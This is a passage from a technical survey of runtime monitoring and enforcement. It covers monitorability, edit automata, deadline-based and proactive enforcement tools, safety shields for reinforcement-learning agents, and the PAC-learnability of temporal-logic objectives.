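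Falcone and colleagues proposed a new definition of monitorability. A property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if no valid finite trace gets the same verdict as an invalid one. With four verdicts, every property in Manna and Pnueli's classification is monitorable, including R2. They also claimed that with three verdicts exactly the safety and guarantee properties are monitorable, but Aceto and colleagues found counterexamples. One is "`ack` happens infinitely often", which is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. It is monitorable under the definition because no finite trace satisfies it, so no valid finite trace can share a verdict with an invalid one.

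A provisional verdict is correct for the events observed so far but guarantees nothing about later ones. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with a light that flashes on and off forever, and the requirement that it be on infinitely often. The light meets the requirement, but the verdict changes at every step, so the last verdict depends only on when the observer stopped looking. Aceto and colleagues make the same criticism in terms of guarantees, noting that revocable verdicts make every property monitorable, including some for which no correct monitor ever reaches a final verdict. In the example service, "currently false" after `req idle idle` fits both a slow service and a dead one. An operator can reasonably raise an alarm if the verdict stays "currently false" for an hour, but that adds a deadline that R2 doesn't contain.

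An enforcing monitor can make better use of the same four verdicts, which correspond to the four operations of Falcone and colleagues' monitors. It doesn't need to predict anything, because it can withhold output until the provisional verdict improves.

### What knowledge of the system adds

All the definitions so far assume that any event can follow any other. Real systems are more restricted, and a monitor with a model of the system can ignore continuations the system can't produce. Bollig therefore defines monitorability for a system and a property together. The pair is monitorable if every observation the system can produce can be extended, by events the system can also produce, until the observer knows whether the property holds.

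One of Bollig's examples is a system that repeats a neutral event *p* for some time, then performs exactly one *r* or one *e* (an error), and then performs *p* forever. The property is that no error ever occurs. A monitor that sees only the trace can never confirm this, because an error could always come next. A monitor that also has a model of the system reports "true" as soon as *r* occurs, because the system never performs both *r* and *e*.

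Knowledge of the system can also settle R2. Suppose a model shows that the service either answers a request on the next step or crashes and then performs only `idle`. The prefix `req idle` then shows that R2 is false, whereas without the model an `ack` could still follow. R2 is monitorable for this service as long as clients can always send another request, because from any point the service could still receive one and crash.

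The observer doesn't have to see the event in question. In another of Bollig's examples, errors are invisible, but the system eventually enters either a recovery mode, which it enters only after an error, or a safe mode, in which no error can occur. From either mode, the observer can tell whether an error has occurred or ever will. Given finite automata for the system and the property, a program can decide whether the pair is monitorable. It builds two machines, one to track whether the observer knows the property holds and one to track whether the observer knows it fails, and then checks whether a final verdict is reachable from every state the system can reach.

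Adding a model never invalidates a verdict, since it only removes continuations that might have contradicted the verdict. But it can make a monitorable property unmonitorable. R1 and R2 together are monitorable only because a `bad` could occur at any time. If the model rules out `bad` but allows the service to do anything else, R1 is certain to hold, and only R2 remains to be monitored, which is unmonitorable on its own.

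These monitors also assume that events arrive intact and in order. Ferguson and colleagues study channels that lose, repeat, swap or corrupt messages, and mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Suppose the service performs `req ack req ack`, but the channel swaps the middle two events. A monitor for R2 with the ban receives `req req ack ack` and reports a violation that never happened, and this verdict is final.

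### Detecting and enforcing compared

The table below compares six properties. Traces may be finite or infinite, and a run that ends is a completed finite trace, so a continuation may also be finite or infinite. If all traces were infinite, every trace would satisfy "the run never ends". "Monitorable" has its usual meaning, and enforcement requires the output to match the input exactly on valid runs. An editing monitor may hold actions back. "Until" is the strong form, (¬`ack`) until `req`.

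| Property | Safety | Liveness | Monitorable | Enforceable by halting | Enforceable by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: `bad` never happens | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An `ack` eventually happens | no | yes | yes | no | only if the empty run is valid |
| R2: an `ack` eventually follows every `req` | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| R2 with the ban | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| The run never ends | no | yes | no | no | no |
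| (¬`ack`) until `req` | no | no | yes | no | only if the empty run is valid |

The two entries are conditional because the target may do nothing, and an empty run contains neither an `ack` nor a `req`. An edit automaton can enforce versions of both properties that exempt the empty run, as Ligatti and colleagues' audit rule does. Falcone and colleagues classify both properties as enforceable even without the exemption, because their test covers only infinite runs.

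An unmonitorable property can still be enforceable, and R2 is an example. No finite observation of the service can settle whether R2 holds, but an edit automaton can enforce it on every run because it only has to track whether a request is outstanding.

A property can also be monitorable but not enforceable by edit automata. With two resources, edit automata can't enforce the rule that every opened resource is eventually closed. Adding R1 to this rule makes the combination monitorable, since a `bad` at any point would settle it. Edit automata still can't enforce the combination, because the valid run they fail on contains no `bad`.

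## 2012–2025: deadlines and events that a monitor cannot stop

An operator who raises an alarm after an hour without an `ack` is checking a requirement with a deadline instead of R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`). The common remedy for liveness properties is to replace "eventually" with "within *k* steps" in this way.

### A deadline turns R2 into a safety property

Take *k* = 3 and call the new requirement D3:

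- D3: three steps never pass after a `req` without an `ack`.

A prefix is bad for D3 exactly when it contains a `req` and the next three events include no `ack`. No continuation can add an `ack` to those three events. The shortest bad prefixes have a `req` followed by three events, each of which is `req`, `idle` or `bad`. There are 3³ = 27 of them, including `req idle idle idle` and `req req idle bad`. Every trace that violates D3 has a bad prefix, so D3 is a safety property.

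The traces `req ack …`, `req idle ack …`, `req idle idle ack …` and so on kept R2 from being a closed set, but only the first three satisfy D3. The third is the closest of these to the unanswered trace. It agrees with that trace for three events, so it is still 1/8 away.

D3 is not equivalent to R2. In the trace `req ack req idle ack req idle idle ack …`, each answer takes one step longer than the one before. Every request gets an answer, so R2 holds, but the trace eventually misses any fixed deadline. Someone has to choose *k*, and if it is too small, a slow but working service will fail the check.

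The deadline solves the problem for a monitor that only observes. The monitor reports a violation as soon as the third step passes without an `ack`, and that verdict is final. Whether the deadline also helps an enforcing monitor depends on what counts as a step.

### Steps and seconds

Schneider showed this with a definition of availability from the security researcher Gligor, under which nobody may have to wait longer than a maximum waiting time (MWT) for a resource. This is a safety property whether MWT is measured in execution steps or in seconds, but a halting monitor can enforce it only when MWT is measured in steps.

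When a deadline is counted in steps, the monitor can stop the count by halting the target. In the example service, it lets `req idle idle` through and halts the service unless the next action is `ack`. The output satisfies D3 because three steps never passed. But the client still has no answer, and `req idle idle` violates R2 as a completed trace.

We could close this loophole by requiring that an `ack` actually arrive within three steps of every `req`. A run that halts after `req` then violates the requirement, although `req ack` satisfies it. A monitor therefore cannot enforce the requirement by halting, for the same reason as R2. It can enforce only the version of the deadline that lets the service stop without sending the `ack`.

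Schneider also considered a gentler response than halting, in which the monitor notifies the target that it has refused a step and the target tries another. Schneider's example of a policy that does not always allow this is the step-based version of availability. After `req idle idle`, the only acceptable step is `ack`, so if the service can't answer yet, the monitor has to halt it.

When a deadline is measured in seconds, halting the target does not stop the deadline from passing. The monitor's automaton must receive a new input symbol whenever time advances, and these symbols keep coming after the target has stopped. As Schneider remarks, one can stop an individual clock but not the passage of time. Halting monitors therefore can't enforce some safety properties that a program can easily check.

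### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider assumed that the monitor had control over its target. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this control part of the definition of enforcement. They divide a system's actions into controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and only-observable actions, which it can see but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. An administrator's decision to give a user new permissions is also only observable for many monitors, although they can take it into account when controlling other actions.

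Two policies about time show the difference. In both, the system sends the monitor a `tick` after each time unit, and time never stops.

- P1: no `login` may happen for 3 time units after a `fail`.
- P2: a `deliver` must follow every `request` within 3 time units.

Basin and colleagues treat `tick` and `fail` as only observable, meaning that a monitor can observe them but not prevent them. P1 would be unnecessary if the monitor could prevent failures. They count a `login` as too early if three or fewer ticks separate it from the `fail`, and a delivery as late once a fourth tick has passed.

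| Policy | Trace so far | Next action | Violation? | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | `fail tick` | `login` | yes | yes |
| P1 | `fail tick tick tick tick` | `login` | no | no need |
| P2 | `request tick tick tick` | `deliver` | no | no need |
| P2 | `request tick tick tick` | `tick` | yes | no |

P1 is enforceable. The monitor counts the ticks since the last `fail` and blocks every `login` until the fourth.

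P2 is not enforceable. The monitor has to accept `request tick tick tick`, because a `deliver` could come next and make the run valid. It can't prevent the next `tick`, so it must also accept `request tick tick tick tick`, which violates P2. If the monitor controls requests, it could avoid the violation by refusing every `request`, but that would also stop every run in which the delivery arrives on time.

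P1 and P2 are both safety properties in the ordinary sense. To separate them, Basin and colleagues generalise the definition. Let *U* be the set of traces that can occur at all, and *O* the set of only-observable actions. *P* is a safety property relative to *U* and *O* if every trace in *U* that violates *P* has a prefix that

- does not end in an action from *O*, and
- has no continuation in *U* that satisfies *P*.

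A violating run must become irreparable no later than some action that the monitor could have refused. Every violation of P1 has an irreparable prefix that ends in the early `login`. The trace `request tick tick tick tick` violates P2, but its only prefixes that do not end in `tick` are the empty trace and `request`. A timely `deliver` can still complete both. If *O* is empty and *U* contains every finite and infinite trace, the definition reduces to ordinary safety.

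Basin and colleagues then prove that a halting monitor can enforce *P* if and only if three conditions hold:

- *P* is a safety property relative to *U* and *O*.
- A program can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a valid trace in *U*.
- The empty trace satisfies *P*.

The theorem also assumes that a program can recognise the finite traces in *U*. Apart from the stricter notion of safety, these are essentially the conditions Ligatti and colleagues gave for halting monitors.

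The same distinction matters for policies without clocks. Suppose that after a `fail`, a system must undo all its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. The policy is enforceable if the monitor can prevent a `fail`. If the monitor can only observe a `fail`, a second one may occur during the undoing and break the rule before the monitor can act.

### Deciding whether a policy is enforceable

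An engineer would like to find out before deployment whether a policy is like P1 or like P2. For a policy given as a deterministic finite automaton, one can look for a reachable state from which an only-observable action leads to a violation. In the automaton for P2, the state after the third `tick` is one. For richer ways of writing policies, Basin and colleagues found that the question can be much harder:

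| How the policy is written | Difficulty of deciding enforceability |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton, possibly nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear-time temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | undecidable |

EXPSPACE-complete problems are as hard as any that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Time limits make the problem harder because a formula can state a limit of a million ticks in seven digits, but the translation into ordinary temporal logic has to spell out every tick. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack, which the undo policy needs to remember the order of earlier actions. The question is undecidable for these automata even if the monitor controls every action.

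When a policy given as a finite automaton or a formula is enforceable, the same constructions produce the monitor. This monitor works like a security automaton, but it terminates the system only at controllable actions.

### Partial control over insertion

Basin and colleagues' monitors can only terminate the system, so one question about each action is enough: can the monitor prevent it? For a monitor that can also insert actions, like an edit automaton, we also have to ask whether it can produce the action itself. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by both questions:

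| | Monitor can suppress it | Monitor cannot suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor can insert it | opening a file | an extra delay before a request is processed |
| Monitor cannot insert it | receiving a user's input | a clock tick |

They call an action "controllable" only if the monitor can both suppress and insert it, a narrower definition than Basin and colleagues'. Earlier models are special cases. Schneider's monitors can suppress every action but insert none, while edit automata can suppress and insert every action.

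Giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of properties it can enforce. A monitor that can observe every action but control none can enforce only the property that all traces satisfy.

Ligatti and colleagues had listed bounded availability, the rule that a program must release a resource in time, as enforceable. Khoury and Hallé also point out that this holds only if the monitor can suppress and reinsert every action between acquiring the resource and releasing it. The edit automaton for R2 relies on the same assumption. Suppose the service attempts the valid run `req tick ack`. If the monitor holds back the `req`, the `tick` happens anyway, and the outside world observes `tick req ack` instead.

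A monitor that can't delay anything may still be able to insert actions afterwards. Khoury and Hallé study this case under a looser form of transparency, which accepts any output that keeps all the target's actions, however many the monitor adds. If the monitor can insert every action, it can enforce any renewal property that is also a liveness property, because adding finitely many actions can always repair the trace. R2 is such a property. The monitor lets the `req` out and adds an `ack`, even if the service was about to send its own. Khoury and Hallé concede that this standard may be too permissive to be realistic.

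### Acting just before the deadline

A deadline allows a monitor to insert a missing action without disturbing valid runs. The monitor can wait until the last permitted moment and act only if the target has not. A monitor that only responds to the target's actions cannot do this, because it must act while the target is doing nothing.

*In the Nick of Time* (Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, 2016) called this proactive enforcement. Its monitor computes from the policy which of the target's existing functions to trigger, so nobody has to specify remedies by hand. The policies could not refer to data such as a particular user or record. Hublet, Lima and colleagues removed that restriction in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024) with a tool called WhyEnf.

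WhyEnf distinguishes events it can cause, events it can suppress and events it can only observe. It responds to each event the system reports, and it can also send a command just before each tick of the clock. One of its policies comes from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR: if a user asks a company to delete some data, the company must do so within 30 days. In an example from Hublet and colleagues, a user asks on day 10 and the system does nothing more until day 50:

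| Day | What the monitor receives | Days left | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the deletion request | 30 | none |
| 11 | nothing but the passage of time | 29 | none |
| 39 | nothing but the passage of time | 1 | none |
| 40 | nothing but the passage of time | 0 | delete the data |
| 50 | the system's next action | – | none |

If the company had deleted the data on day 25, the monitor would have sent no command. The same method makes P2 enforceable if the monitor can cause a `deliver`. The monitor waits through three ticks and triggers the delivery just before the fourth.

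WhyEnf accepts an obligation to cause an action only if the obligation has a finite time limit. Without one, there is no last moment at which the monitor must act, so it might put the action off forever. One of the GDPR policies requires a company to eventually delete all the data it collects. WhyEnf can enforce this only with an added time limit, and it then also interferes with companies that would have deleted the data after that limit.

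Hublet and colleagues prove that a transparent monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. This is consistent with the result that edit automata enforce R2, because WhyEnf has to respond to each event at once and can't hold it back. The argument that rules out R2 for halting monitors therefore applies to WhyEnf too.

### What proactive enforcement assumes

The guarantee covers the events that the monitor sees, and it extends to the system's real behaviour only under further conditions. The monitor must receive events in the order in which the system performs the actions. It must also keep up with the clock. If *t* is the time between two ticks, Hublet and colleagues require

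*t* > *s* + 2*c* + *e*

where *s* is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the monitor's commands, *c* is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and *e* is the longest time the monitor needs to respond. A deadline in days leaves plenty of room, while a deadline in milliseconds may leave none.

Each event must also correspond to the right operation in the program. Policies use abstract events such as "delete", while programs perform concrete operations on files and databases. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) makes developers responsible for connecting the two, so that actions report the right events and the system changes its behaviour as the policy requires. If the "delete" command only hides a record, the monitor's trace is valid even though the data still exists.

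An action that the monitor causes can trigger the policy again, sometimes without end. Suppose a rule says that whenever event A occurs with a number *x*, A must also occur with *x* + 1. One occurrence of A would oblige the monitor to cause infinitely many more. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presented WhyEnf's successor, EnfGuard, in 2025. EnfGuard rejects such rules before it starts. No program can decide, for every policy that refers to data in this way, whether the policy is enforceable, so both tools accept only formulas whose form guarantees that they are.

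### Measured speed

To test WhyEnf, Hublet and colleagues replayed a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days at increasing speeds. WhyEnf kept up on all six enforceable policies at 400,000 times the original speed, which compresses a day of the log into about a fifth of a second. At that speed, events arrived at an average of 51 per second, and the slowest response took 96 milliseconds. On the two policies that only create obligations for the future, the slowest responses took 14 and 19 milliseconds, with about 600 events arriving per second.

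EnfGuard handles more complex policies, such as raising an alert when the servers in one data centre reboot unusually often within half an hour. It could express all 39 policies in its test set and enforce 38 of them in real time, while WhyEnf could express 17. It processed 20 to 200 events per second on policies that often required it to compute statistics or cause actions, and 1,000 to 14,000 on simpler ones. On the GDPR policies it was 1.5 to 30 times faster than WhyEnf.

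These tests replayed recorded logs, so they measure *e* but not *s* or *c*. They show that the monitor can decide in time, but a target that responds slowly could still miss the deadline.

### What the monitor must be able to do

However fast a monitor is, it can enforce a rule of the form "if A happens, B must happen" only if it can suppress A or cause B. One of the GDPR policies requires a company to eventually use any data it collects, so that it does not collect data needlessly. The monitor in the test system can't enforce this policy because it can't block data collection or cause data use, although it can block use. Adding a 30-day limit would make the policy a safety property whose violations any monitor could detect, but this monitor still couldn't enforce it.

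A deadline therefore moves the difficulty from what the monitor can observe to what it can do. The monitor can easily delete a record on day 40 because the system already has a function for it and the result is the same whoever calls it. But if an `ack` has to contain an answer that only the service can work out, a monitor that sends an empty `ack` just before the deadline satisfies the formula without giving the client that answer.

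## 2015–2026: safety shields on learning agents

Some systems can't stop or wait. A traffic-light controller has to show a combination of lights at every moment, so a monitor that rejects one combination must choose another at once. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed enforcing monitors for hardware of this kind in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) and called them shields. A shield receives each output and immediately passes on either that output or a different one. It can't halt the system, delay an output or insert extra steps.

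Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red while an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- The green light can't pass from one road to the other unless both lights are red in between.

The shield needs no memory for the first two rules. It shows green on the highway if the controller outputs green there and no emergency vehicle is coming. It shows green on the farm road under the same conditions, unless the controller also outputs green for the highway. The third rule requires memory. Suppose the farm road has the green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield may leave the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which a correct controller would have chosen. It therefore keeps track of both possibilities until a later output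 rules one out.

Bloem and colleagues require correctness and minimum interference, which correspond to soundness and transparency. As in Ammann's traffic-light kernel, permanent red satisfies all the rules. Minimum interference stops the shield from imposing permanent red, but the controller can still choose it. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) sets similar limits for monitors that edit both a program's inputs and its outputs. An edit automaton enforces R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`) by holding requests back, but these monitors can't do that because they must release exactly one event for each event they receive.

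### A shield for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step it observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible.

An agent that learns by trial and error may discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a shield that blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. The shield can either offer the agent only safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, someone has to supply a model of the environment, though the model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety.

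Consider an environment with five states:

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | stay at 0, or go to 1 |
| 1 (junction) | go to 0, 2 or 3 |
| 2 (goal) | go to 0 |
| 3 (ledge) | go to 4 |
| 4 (fall) | stay at 4 |

The safety requirement is that the agent never reaches state 4. To compute the shield, we start with all the other states and repeatedly remove any state from which every move leaves the set:

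1. The set is {0, 1, 2, 3}. The only move from 3 leads to 4, so we remove 3.
2. The set is now {0, 1, 2}. The agent can stay at 0, and it can return to 0 from 1 or 2, so we remove nothing more.

The result, {0, 1, 2}, is the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy avoids the fall forever. The shield blocks every move out of this region, and the only such move is from the junction to the ledge.

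Stepping onto the ledge doesn't violate the requirement, so a halting monitor could allow that step and then stop the agent before it fell. A shield can't stop the agent, and the only move from the ledge leads to the fall, so the shield has to prevent the step onto the ledge. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

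An agent that stays at 0 forever never triggers this shield, because all its moves stay inside the winning region. However long it has waited, the goal is still only two moves away. An agent that walks back and forth between 0 and 1 never triggers the shield either, so both agents stay safe without ever reaching the goal.

### Safety games

In the five-state model, the agent alone decides its next state. Most environments are less predictable, so Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a safety game between the agent and the environment. The environment can make any move the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A state now belongs to the winning region only if the agent can stay safe from there whatever the environment does.

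One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100 before the valve could close again.

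A safety game has a single most permissive shield, which blocks only the actions that could take the system out of the winning region. Any safe shield must block those actions, because outside that region the environment can force a violation. It can allow every other action, because the system stays in the winning region, where another safe action is always available. There is no most permissive shield for reaching the goal, which complicates shields that enforce progress. A shield could let the agent wait at 0 ten times, eleven times, or any other finite number of times, but combining all these permissions would let it wait forever.

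The shield therefore interferes only when it must, given the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by showing that, for every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far in which the action would have been dangerous. This environment gives every response the model allows a positive probability. So if the model lets the environment force a violation in finitely many steps, a violation has positive probability whatever the agent does next. The real environment may be less dangerous, so a shield built from a coarse model may block harmless actions.

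### Violations and reward in the first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. In the smaller grid, it was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and in the larger one it had to avoid a moving opponent. A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without crashing. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. In the water tank, the agent had to find an energy-efficient way to work the valve.

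| Setting | Time to compute the shield | Violations | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | 2 seconds | none with the shield | faster learning with the shield |
| 15×9 grid | 0.6 seconds | none with the shield | best path found by only one shielded version |
| Car | 2 seconds | none with the shield; crashes continued to the end without it | faster learning with the shield |
| *Seaquest* | not stated | none with the shield | about the same with and without |
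| Water tank | under 1 second | ruled out by the shield if the model is right | best policy reached with and without, but sooner with the shield |

The two outcomes differ most clearly in *Seaquest*, where the shield eliminated the violations but left the score unchanged. In the larger grid, all the shielded robots were safe, but most settled on a longer path than necessary. The one that found the best path ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the first safe one. This robot received no penalty for the unsafe actions it had ranked higher. Ranking also speeds up learning, because the robot can update its estimates for several actions at once.

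Penalties alone were a poor substitute for the shield. In the smaller grid, an unshielded robot given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot without those penalties did.

The shield has to stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the ordinary reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even if the agent receives a penalty instead, its final policy may contain unsafe actions.

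### When some risk is acceptable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely that violation is. Suppose wind sometimes blows an agent onto the ledge when it heads from the junction to the goal. Even if this happens only once in a million attempts, the shield has to block the move to the goal too. The agent can still go back and forth between 0 and 1, so the safety requirement holds, but the agent can never reach the goal.

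Probabilistic shields instead aim to keep the probability of a violation within some limit, and there is no longer a single most permissive shield. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment with chance events). Suppose an agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one that always ends in disaster, and the permitted probability of disaster is 0.5. An agent that would take the risky action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to meet disaster. The shield observes only the room the agent is actually in, so it must either allow the risky action in both rooms, which is unsafe, or block it in at least one, which interferes with an agent that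 was within the limit.

A second 2026 design, from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, avoids this limit by requiring more information from the agent. The agent receives a budget for the probability of violation and must divide it among the possible outcomes before chance decides between them. In the two-room example, it can assign a probability of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. The shield then allows the risky action in the first room only. The shield can therefore admit every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the shields of Heck and colleagues receive only the history and the agent's current choice.

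The main aim of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues was to build shields when nobody knows the transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state to another. They estimate each probability from samples, compute a confidence interval around it, and design the shield for the worst values in those intervals. They tested this on media streaming, a grid world with bombs and the game *Pacman*, with two variants of each. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, set the overall confidence at 95 per cent, and compared four shields:

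- one computed from the true probabilities
- one that treated the estimates as exact
- a robust shield that knew which transitions were possible
- a robust shield that had to learn this too, given a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition.

The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever there was enough data to build them. The shield that treated its estimates as exact frequently fell short with small and moderate samples. That shield often earned more reward than the robust shields, but broke the safety limit in doing so. The robust shields earned little reward when data were scarce and approached the reward of the fully informed shield as the data grew. In one *Pacman* variant, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the required probability.

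These safety rates are coarse because each is based on 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so one failure changes a run's rate by almost seven percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from the theorem that every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit if the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would allow the shield to be less cautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies shields recomputed as the agent learns. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield assumes 30 per cent and blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data about it. An optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and allows the action, so the agent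 gathers data but may exceed the limit.

### The learner supplies the progress

Since the shield allows an agent to wait at 0 forever, only the agent's own learning can take it to the goal. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another environment of the usual kind. But they converge to the policy with the most reward, which need not make progress. In the five-state model, suppose each move to a different state has a reward of −1, staying put has a reward of 0, and reaching the goal adds 1. A round trip from 0 through 1 and 2 then has a total reward of −2, so the best policy is to wait.

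An agent can learn the wrong behavior even if it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Most algorithms discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 for each step of delay. If the reward is 1, a one-step shortcut that succeeds half the time is worth 0.45, while a ten-step route that always succeeds is worth about 0.35, so the agent will prefer the shortcut. Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted rewards avoids this kind of mismatch in every environment.

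Alternatively, an agent can be trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the temporal-logic formula itself. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when an algorithm can guarantee success after a finite amount of training. Their standard was PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For any error ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but the same bound must work for every environment of that size.

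They proved that this is possible if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. "An `ack` happens within the first three steps" meets this condition, but R1 (`bad` never happens) and R2 do not. The deadline version of R2 is a safety property, but it also fails the condition because it applies to every request in an endless run. The objectives that qualify form the strong class of monitorable properties, for which a monitor reaches a final verdict on every trace.

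### Why finite data are not enough

The proof starts with two environments that an agent can't tell apart. Each has a waiting state, a goal and a trap, and the agent can't leave the goal or the trap once it gets there. In the first environment, action *a*₁ leads from the waiting state to the goal with probability *p*, and *a*₂ leads to the trap with probability *p*. Otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. In the second environment, the actions swap roles. The objective is to reach the goal eventually, and in each environment an agent that always chooses the right action succeeds with probability 1.

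1. Until some sample shows a move out of the waiting state, the data look the same in both environments. No single policy is close to optimal in both (for ε below 1/2), so in at least one of them the algorithm fails with probability at least 1/2.
2. The probability that *N* samples include no such move is at least (1 − *p*)ᴺ.
3. The overall failure probability in that environment is therefore at least ½(1 − *p*)ᴺ. This must not exceed δ, which gives

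*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

With δ = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least 161 samples if *p* is 0.01, 1,609 if *p* is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. The agent doesn't know *p*, which can be arbitrarily small, so no finite number of samples is enough for every environment.

The argument extends to every formula without a bounded horizon, because each has some repeating trace whose verdict can be reversed at any time. For both R1 and R2, the trace is `idle` forever, which satisfies the requirement. A `bad` reverses the verdict for R1, and a `req` followed by silence reverses it for R2. Yang and colleagues build two environments around this trace. In both, waiting repeats it, one exit continues it forever, and the other exit reverses the verdict, so satisfying the formula means taking the right exit.

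The limit thus applies to safety objectives as well as liveness objectives. A classical shield can still guarantee safety because its model already specifies which transitions are possible. The robust shield that has to learn the possible transitions faces the same difficulty as the learner, since no number of samples can show that a transition never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore give it a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur.

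Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-environment example, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose sharply as *p* fell, so a user who doesn't know *p* can't tell how much training is enough.

### Later answers

The most direct response is to give the algorithm more information about the environment. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) traces the negative result mainly to not knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) instead give their algorithm what they call the recurrence time. This is the number of steps after which a run has very probably settled into a group of states it will never leave and visited each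 of them twice. The algorithm then finds a near-optimal policy from polynomially many samples. It treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as if it led to success, which gives the agent a reason to explore instead of waiting.

Users who know only the minimum transition probability can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time, but the bound can be huge. The formula of Perez and colleagues gives about three million steps for five states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends this approach to two-player games, again by assuming a bound on a property of the environment. The number of samples grows roughly with 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the permitted error requires about a thousand times as many samples.

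Another response is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that an objective is learnable if a program can compute its value to any desired accuracy from a long enough prefix. Discounted reward meets this condition because distant steps hardly affect the total. If an objective has only the values "satisfied" and "violated", a close enough approximation determines which one applies, so the condition again requires a bounded horizon.

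The remaining option is to require success only in the limit, with no guarantee after finite training. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) does this by converting formulas into long-run average rewards. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, avoid rewards and let the algorithm guess the minimum transition probability. In stage *k* it assumes that this probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 1/1,000, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024. Eventually ε becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, after which any near-optimal policy is optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

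After some finite stage, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies. The timing of that stage depends on the minimum transition probability and the gap between policies, neither of which the agent knows. "From some point on, every policy is optimal" is a persistence property, so no finite record of training can confirm it.

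## 2023–2026: shields that use a model to enforce progress

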